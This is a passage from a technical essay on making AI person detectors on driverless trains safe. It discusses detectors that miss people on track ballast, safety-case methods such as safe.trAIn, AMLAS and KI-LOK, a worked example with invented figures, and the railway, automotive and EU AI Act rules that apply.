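Part of the conflict disappears if a separate component handles context. In *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025), a design for trams, one network finds the rails and another finds objects, and neither uses the other's result. A rule-based stage then works out how far each object is from the track. The object detector can still learn a background cue, but judging danger is no longer a reason to tolerate one.

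### Changing the system around the model

A second sensor helps if it doesn't rely on the same background cue. Suppose a lidar misses 20 percent of people whatever they stand on, and the train brakes if either sensor reports someone. The invented miss rate in operation then falls from 4.12 to 0.82 percent, but the lidar's false alarms are added to the camera's. The improvement applies only within the lidar's range, and Brucker and colleagues say that a train's braking distance exceeds the range of common lidar and stereo cameras. At the deceleration assumed earlier, a lidar with a range of 100 metres can protect a train at up to about 45 km/h, and a faster train depends on the camera again.

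Operators can reduce the risk without new equipment by running trains more slowly. If a ballast background shortens the detection distance from 240 to 150 metres, a train has to travel at 55 km/h instead of 70 to be able to stop in time. This adds a little over two minutes on a 10-kilometre section. Lower speed doesn't protect a person whom the detector misses until they are a few metres away, and overall recall doesn't measure how often that happens. Before engineers can choose a speed, they need to know how far away the detector first picks people up against ballast.

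The operator can also narrow the operational design domain, for example to lines with fences between the crossings. Fences reduce how often a train meets anyone on ballast, which lowers the hazard rate even though the detector is no better. The operator can't exclude ballast itself, because nearly every line has it. The domain can limit where, when and how fast the train runs, but it can't control where trespassers go. A restriction is therefore more useful against a background found only in certain places, such as a tunnel or a city centre, than against one that depends on where a person stands.

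A monitor for unfamiliar scenes learns what the training images look like and raises an alarm when a new image differs too much from them. The train can then slow down or hand over to a human operator. This should help in a snowstorm or when the lens is dirty, but the monitor would probably not raise an alarm for a person on open ballast. The training images contain many people and plenty of open ballast, and only the combination is rare. A person of 500 pixels also makes up only 0.025 percent of a two-megapixel image, so the scene as a whole looks normal. To detect the person, the monitor would have to examine the track patch by patch, as Brucker and colleagues' network does, and avoid false alarms from sand, litter and weeds along the line.

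## What should the safety case say, and what do the rules require?

Before a train with the invented detector can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince an independent assessor that the train is safe enough. Manufacturers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument made up of claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions behind them. Background dependence is hard to fit into such an argument because assessors compare a system with written requirements, and people don't write requirements about cues they haven't noticed.

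### How safe.trAIn built its argument

The safe.trAIn project wrote an example safety case for obstacle detection on its driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the method, which starts from a list of 22 *AI safety concerns*. These are problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* works through four steps for the project's track detector:

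1. Choose the concerns that apply to the system.
2. Break each concern down into goals concrete enough to measure.
3. Attach to each goal a *verifiable requirement*, which a reviewer can answer with yes or no.
4. Apply measurements and countermeasures in the phase of the life cycle where the concern arises, and repeat them until the system meets the requirement.

Inaccurate labels are a good example, because one annotator may mark only the metal rails as track while another marks the whole track bed. Networks cope fairly well with random labelling errors, but they learn consistent ones. The paper therefore requires annotators to pass a test on the labelling guidelines, and human inspectors to check a set share of the labels. Engineers also train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately altered ones. The two versions may differ in performance P on the same test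 images by no more than a set limit:

|P(accurate labels) − P(altered labels)| ≤ ε

For robustness, the requirement is

P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is a test set for one condition and vᵢ is the lowest acceptable performance. The conditions listed for the track detector are sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The object's surroundings are not among them. Engineers could add them without changing the method, by treating each background group as another condition. The paper also has a goal for unknown weaknesses, under which engineers collect examples that make the model fail and set a limit for those too. A person on ballast could turn up there, but the paper leaves open how engineers would find such examples.

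Zeller and Schnitzer then assign every concern to a phase of the life cycle. Engineers deal with poor data splits while they prepare the data, with overfitting during training, and with problems in the field by running the system on test tracks or in shadow mode. A software pipeline produces much of the evidence automatically, and experts judge results that have no clear pass mark.

The 22 concerns don't include reliance on spurious cues. The closest are insufficient data representation, missing data understanding and lack of explainability, and a project could deal with all three without comparing the model's performance against ballast and paving backgrounds. Zeller and Schnitzer don't claim their list is complete, and they recommend adding concerns that a particular use brings to light, so reliance on spurious cues deserves its own entry.

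### What the project could not demonstrate

For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods or documents. They dismiss one, concept drift, on the grounds that a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | A demonstration that the gap is harmless; the project had only a theoretical argument |
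| Corner cases | Methods for finding the corner cases of an operational design domain, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Data drift | Existing methods for noticing changed conditions, which the project had not applied to its train |

The gap between synthetic and real data matters most for background dependence, because the test that confirms a dependence usually relies on edited images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* proposes two requirements for such data. The model's average performance must be similar on real and synthetic images, and so must its *neural activation patterns* (the values its neurons take when it processes an image). The paper includes the second requirement because performance comparisons depend heavily on which datasets the engineers use.

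The control edit, which replaces paving with other paving, measures the effect of editing on detection more directly than the activation check does. Engineers could apply the activation check to real and edited photos of people on ballast, but the two sets of activations can be similar overall and still differ in the few features that determine whether a distant person passes the detection threshold.

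Data drift matters even if the people themselves never change, because the places where they walk on the track can change. For example, a new housing estate might create a shortcut across open ballast. If the detector is worse at finding people on ballast, it would then miss more people overall, even though its performance on each surface had stayed the same.

The project was also short of test data. According to Röhrig (2025) in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report from the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, this delayed the whole project, so the assessors received the final safety case only near the end.

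### AMLAS and the KI-LOK method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a guide that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the system's safety goals instead of a list of AI weaknesses. For each stage of model development, it provides an argument pattern that links those goals to the evidence the stage should produce. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it too generic because it doesn't assume any particular weakness of AI. They also point out that when Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for a pedestrian-braking system in 2023, the argument became huge even though the operational design domain was very narrow. They doubt that anyone could tell whether the argument was complete.

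*Landscape of AI safety concerns* criticises the size of AMLAS, but its own method has the same problem, since the paper expects a table with many rows for a complex system. The two approaches are compatible, and safe.trAIn based part of its development process on AMLAS.

Roßbach and colleagues start from the operating environment. They published their method in 2024 as part of KI-LOK, a German project on testing AI components for railways. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the final report of Düsseldorf university's part in the project, summarise its four parts:

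- **Ontology:** a formal description of everything the train may meet, with probabilities.
- **Test cases:** realistic scenes from a 3D simulator that vary the track, weather and objects.
- **Evaluation:** tests of the AI component alone and within the whole system, including a search for weak spots.
- **Monitoring:** checks on the component's output while the train is running.

If the test results are not good enough, the engineers either change the operational design domain or improve the component with more data. This process produces an estimate of how often the AI will make errors in service, which can support other parts of the safety case. The estimate holds only if the test data are representative.

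*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report from one of KI-LOK's industrial partners, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises cats better than dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of mostly cats and 86 percent on one of mostly dogs. Wiesbrock proposes that experts state how common each condition is and how conditions depend on each other, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination of conditions, and testers draw their test cases according to those probabilities.

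Applying the method to the invented detector would require knowing the share of trespassers who stand on ballast. Operators may not know this, and experts' guesses could be far off. Wiesbrock also argues that a single failed test reveals little about an AI system, because some errors always remain and engineers can't fix them one by one like ordinary bugs. This is true of scattered errors, but misses that share a cause are more like an ordinary bug, because one change to the training data may remove most of them.

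The monitoring part would probably help the invented detector least. KI-LOK tested Certified Control, in which a simple conventional program checks each railway sign that the network reports. In simulated shunting, the network alone reported so many false stop signals that the train could hardly move, and the checker removed nearly all of them. The checker also rejected some signs that the network had recognised correctly, but a further safeguard stopped the train wherever the map showed a signal that the system had not detected. Leuschel and colleagues see little prospect of extending the checker to other kinds of object. The safeguard wouldn't work for trespassers either, because no map shows where they will be.

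All three methods can overlook the ballast because each relies on somebody to include it, whether in a safety requirement (AMLAS), the list of concerns or conditions (safe.trAIn) or the ontology (KI-LOK). Testing the program more thoroughly doesn't solve this. Thomas and Conrad explain that a single random image can run most of a network's code, so the usual measures of code coverage mean little. *KI-LOK*, a summary of the project, reports that measures of how many neurons the tests activate did not prove effective either. A safety case therefore needs evidence of a deliberate search for unlabelled cues, whichever method its writers choose.

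### A short argument for the level crossing

Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operational design domain into small slices, called micro operational design domains. One slice could be "a person on ballast in daylight". Each slice gets its own requirement, and engineers check that the training data represent the slice and that the model performs well in it.

A requirement for each background also removes the need to know where people stand. Overall recall is the weighted mean Σ w_b r_b, and the weights w_b add up to 1. If the recall r_b is at least 99 percent on every background, then

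Σ w_b r_b ≥ 0.99 · Σ w_b = 0.99,

whatever the weights are.

Suppose the engineers have retrained the detector, added a lidar and limited the train's speed. They adopt safe.trAIn's target of 1 percent for missed people. A short version of their argument, with invented results, might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and at up to 45 km/h, the train misses fewer than 1 percent of people on the track, on paving and on ballast alike. A late detection counts as a miss. |
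| Requirement for each surface | Fewer than 1 percent missed, with 95 percent confidence |
| Requirement on the dependence | Replacing paving with ballast lowers the camera's recall by less than 2 points. |
| Evidence for paving | The camera missed 1 person in 473 encounters on new routes. |
| Evidence for ballast | In 100 staged encounters, the camera missed nobody and the lidar missed 12 people. |
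| Evidence on the dependence | Among 400 people in edited pictures, the camera lost 3 on ballast that it had found on other paving, and gained 2. |
| Remaining doubt | The two sensors may miss the same people, and all the encounters on ballast took place on one test track. |

The camera's result on paving is enough by itself, but its result on ballast isn't. With 97.5 percent confidence in each case, the camera misses fewer than 3.6 percent of people on ballast and the lidar fewer than 20 percent. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in fewer than

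0.036 × 0.20 = 0.72 percent

of encounters, and this holds with at least 95 percent confidence. The independence is an assumption. Because the camera missed nobody in the trial, the trial can't show whether the lidar would have found the people whom the camera misses. Someone lying flat might be hard for both. Without the assumption, 100 encounters in which at least one sensor found the person show only that the joint miss rate is below 3 percent.

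In the edited pictures, recall fell by a net 1 person in 400, or 0.25 points, with an upper 95 percent limit of about 1.2 points. This requirement covers a different risk from the requirement for each surface, because a detector that still relies on paving could pass on the ballast of the test track and then fail on sand, grass or another untested surface. The limit of 2 points is a matter of judgment. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge the same difficulty with their own thresholds, because it is often unclear how one concern affects the safety of the whole train. They leave the decision to a team of railway, safety and AI experts.

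Thomas and Conrad advise engineers to write the safety case during development and to state how uncertain each argument is, so that they can use the uncertainty to decide what to do next. In this example, the engineers should next test both sensors on people who are hard to see, since more encounters on paving would add very little.

### Should an explanation count as evidence?

In this argument, the engineers can cite an attribution map to explain why they suspected the surface, but the evidence that the problem is gone comes from the background-change test.

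Explanations arguably deserve a larger role. Safety standards require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which they can't do with millions of trained weights. Thomas and Conrad suggest specifying the desired behaviour for each slice of the operational design domain, then using explanation methods to identify the parts of the network that produce it. This could restore some traceability. Explanations can also reveal a cue that nobody had listed, while a background-change test covers only the changes its designers chose. Safe.trAIn already accepts evaluations of explainability as evidence that one of its 22 concerns has been addressed.

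Lefebvre Renard and colleagues don't rule out such a role, but insist that anyone who uses explanations for safety or regulation must track and verify the mathematical assumptions behind them. For a person detector, this could mean testing the explanation method on models with a planted background cue similar to ballast in size and texture.

A sensible compromise is to use explanations to support claims about the search for background dependence. The safety case could state that engineers examined maps for 2,000 detections, listed every recurring background feature and tested each one, which an assessor can check. The claim that the detector doesn't depend on the background should rest on tests that change the background itself. If a map highlights the paving but the test finds no effect, the engineers should check that the edit was clean and the test large enough before closing the matter.

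### What to do with a new finding

The following procedure combines published steps with inferences from the evidence on testing and repair:

| Step | What the engineers do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Change the suspected background, keep the object fixed and run a control edit. | Inference from published background-change tests |
| Bound the effect | Calculate the highest plausible miss rate for the affected group, and for operation if that group is common. | Requirements for small slices come from Thomas and Conrad; planning for the worst plausible share is an inference |
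| Repair or restrict | Add data, or narrow the operational design domain. | Leuschel and colleagues |
| Retest | Repeat the measurements until the system meets the requirement, using new encounters each time. | Repetition comes from *Landscape of AI safety concerns*; the use of new encounters is an inference |
| Record | Enter the cue as a concern, with its requirement, evidence and phase of the life cycle. | Zeller and Schnitzer's method, applied to a new concern |
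| Set conditions for reopening | List the events that make the evidence out of date. | Monitoring in service comes from Zeller and Schnitzer; the choice of events is an inference |

If the train is already in service, the speed restriction should come before the background-change test, because a careful test may take weeks. A lower limit delays the train by a few minutes and can be lifted if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

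If the test finds no effect, the engineers should still record the result and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Otherwise a later reader can't tell a thorough test from a quick check of 20 images.

Retesting on the same people is a mistake because each round of repair adapts the model a little more to them. Even if every test uses new encounters, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A detector whose miss rate is exactly the permitted maximum has a 5 percent chance of passing a test at 95 percent confidence. If engineers test five such versions, each on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. They should therefore report every attempt and apply a stricter test after each failure.

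For the invented detector, the engineers should reopen the safety case if they change the camera, retrain the model or start from a different pretrained network. They should also reopen it if the train moves to a new line, the operator lays a new track surface, or people start crossing the track in a new place. A single late detection on an unusual background is also a good reason to review the case, even if the overall miss rate is still within the target.

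### What the railway standards require

The existing rules still apply unchanged to the train as a whole, even if some components use AI. Röhrig names three: the EU's common safety methods for assessing risk; EN 50126, which sets out how to manage reliability and safety over a system's life; and EN 50129, which covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling. The common safety methods offer three ways to justify a risk: following accepted rules, matching a comparable system, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find neither accepted rules nor a comparable system for a detector on open track, which leaves mainly the explicit estimate.

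EN 50716, the standard for railway software, lists AI as "not recommended" for all four safety integrity levels in its table of techniques. For software with only basic integrity, the class below those levels, the table makes no recommendation for or against AI. Annex C describes machine learning as still in development and notes that there is no generally accepted practice for verifying it.

According to Röhrig, a manufacturer can depart from the recommendation if it gives a traceable justification for the specific application. However, it would then also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents. Röhrig suggests filling this gap with guidance such as the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. But there is no ready-made set of measures for a given safety integrity level, so the manufacturer has to prove for each application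 that its measures are effective enough.

This table fits quite well with Thomas and Conrad's estimate that careful work on an AI component alone might achieve basic integrity or perhaps the first safety integrity level. In their view, the design of the whole system has to provide the rest. For the invented train, this would mean relying more on the lidar and on checks against a map.

Safe.trAIn also led to two specifications, described on the *Safe.trAIn* project page of DIN, the German standards institute. DIN DKE SPEC 99002, from March 2025, defines terms for AI in railways. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, from May 2025, provides a classification for describing the operational design domain of fully automated rail vehicles. DIN planned to present both to the European committee for electrical and electronic railway applications.

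Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect SPEC 99004 to help engineers detect when a system has left its intended conditions. It would not help them detect this for a person on open ballast if the project's description of the domain just lists people and ballast as separate permitted items.

### Road vehicles and the law

For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the intended function isn't good enough. Background dependence fits the second description, since the invented detector does what its training taught it. In ISO 21448's terms, a person on ballast would be a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) collects scenarios for cars, trains and aircraft, and manufacturers could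 add unusual backgrounds to such lists.

In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a dissertation on pedestrian detection, Gauerhof (2024) points out that neither standard explains how to make machine learning safe. Gauerhof also warns against choosing a model by its average score, because the model with the highest average may still fall short of the safety requirements, while one with a lower average may meet them. The repaired detector that did worse on the ordinary test set but better in operation is an example.

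ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors or hardware failures. Manufacturers have to build an assurance argument over four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the document doesn't specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet. A manufacturer could therefore follow all four phases without setting a requirement for unusual backgrounds.

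Lefebvre Renard and colleagues place many railway applications in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Under the act as adopted in 2024, however, most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's laws on rail interoperability and vehicle approval. Instead, the European Commission has to take the act's requirements into account when it makes technical rules under those laws. One requirement is that training and test data reflect the setting in which the system will be used, which is relevant to detecting people on ballast. The 2026 Omnibus amended the act, so manufacturers need to check the current text for its scope and dates.

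Road vehicles also come under UN rules. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. A broader draft regulation on automated driving systems relies on a safety case from the manufacturer. The draft regulation binds a manufacturer only once it is in force and the country of approval applies it.
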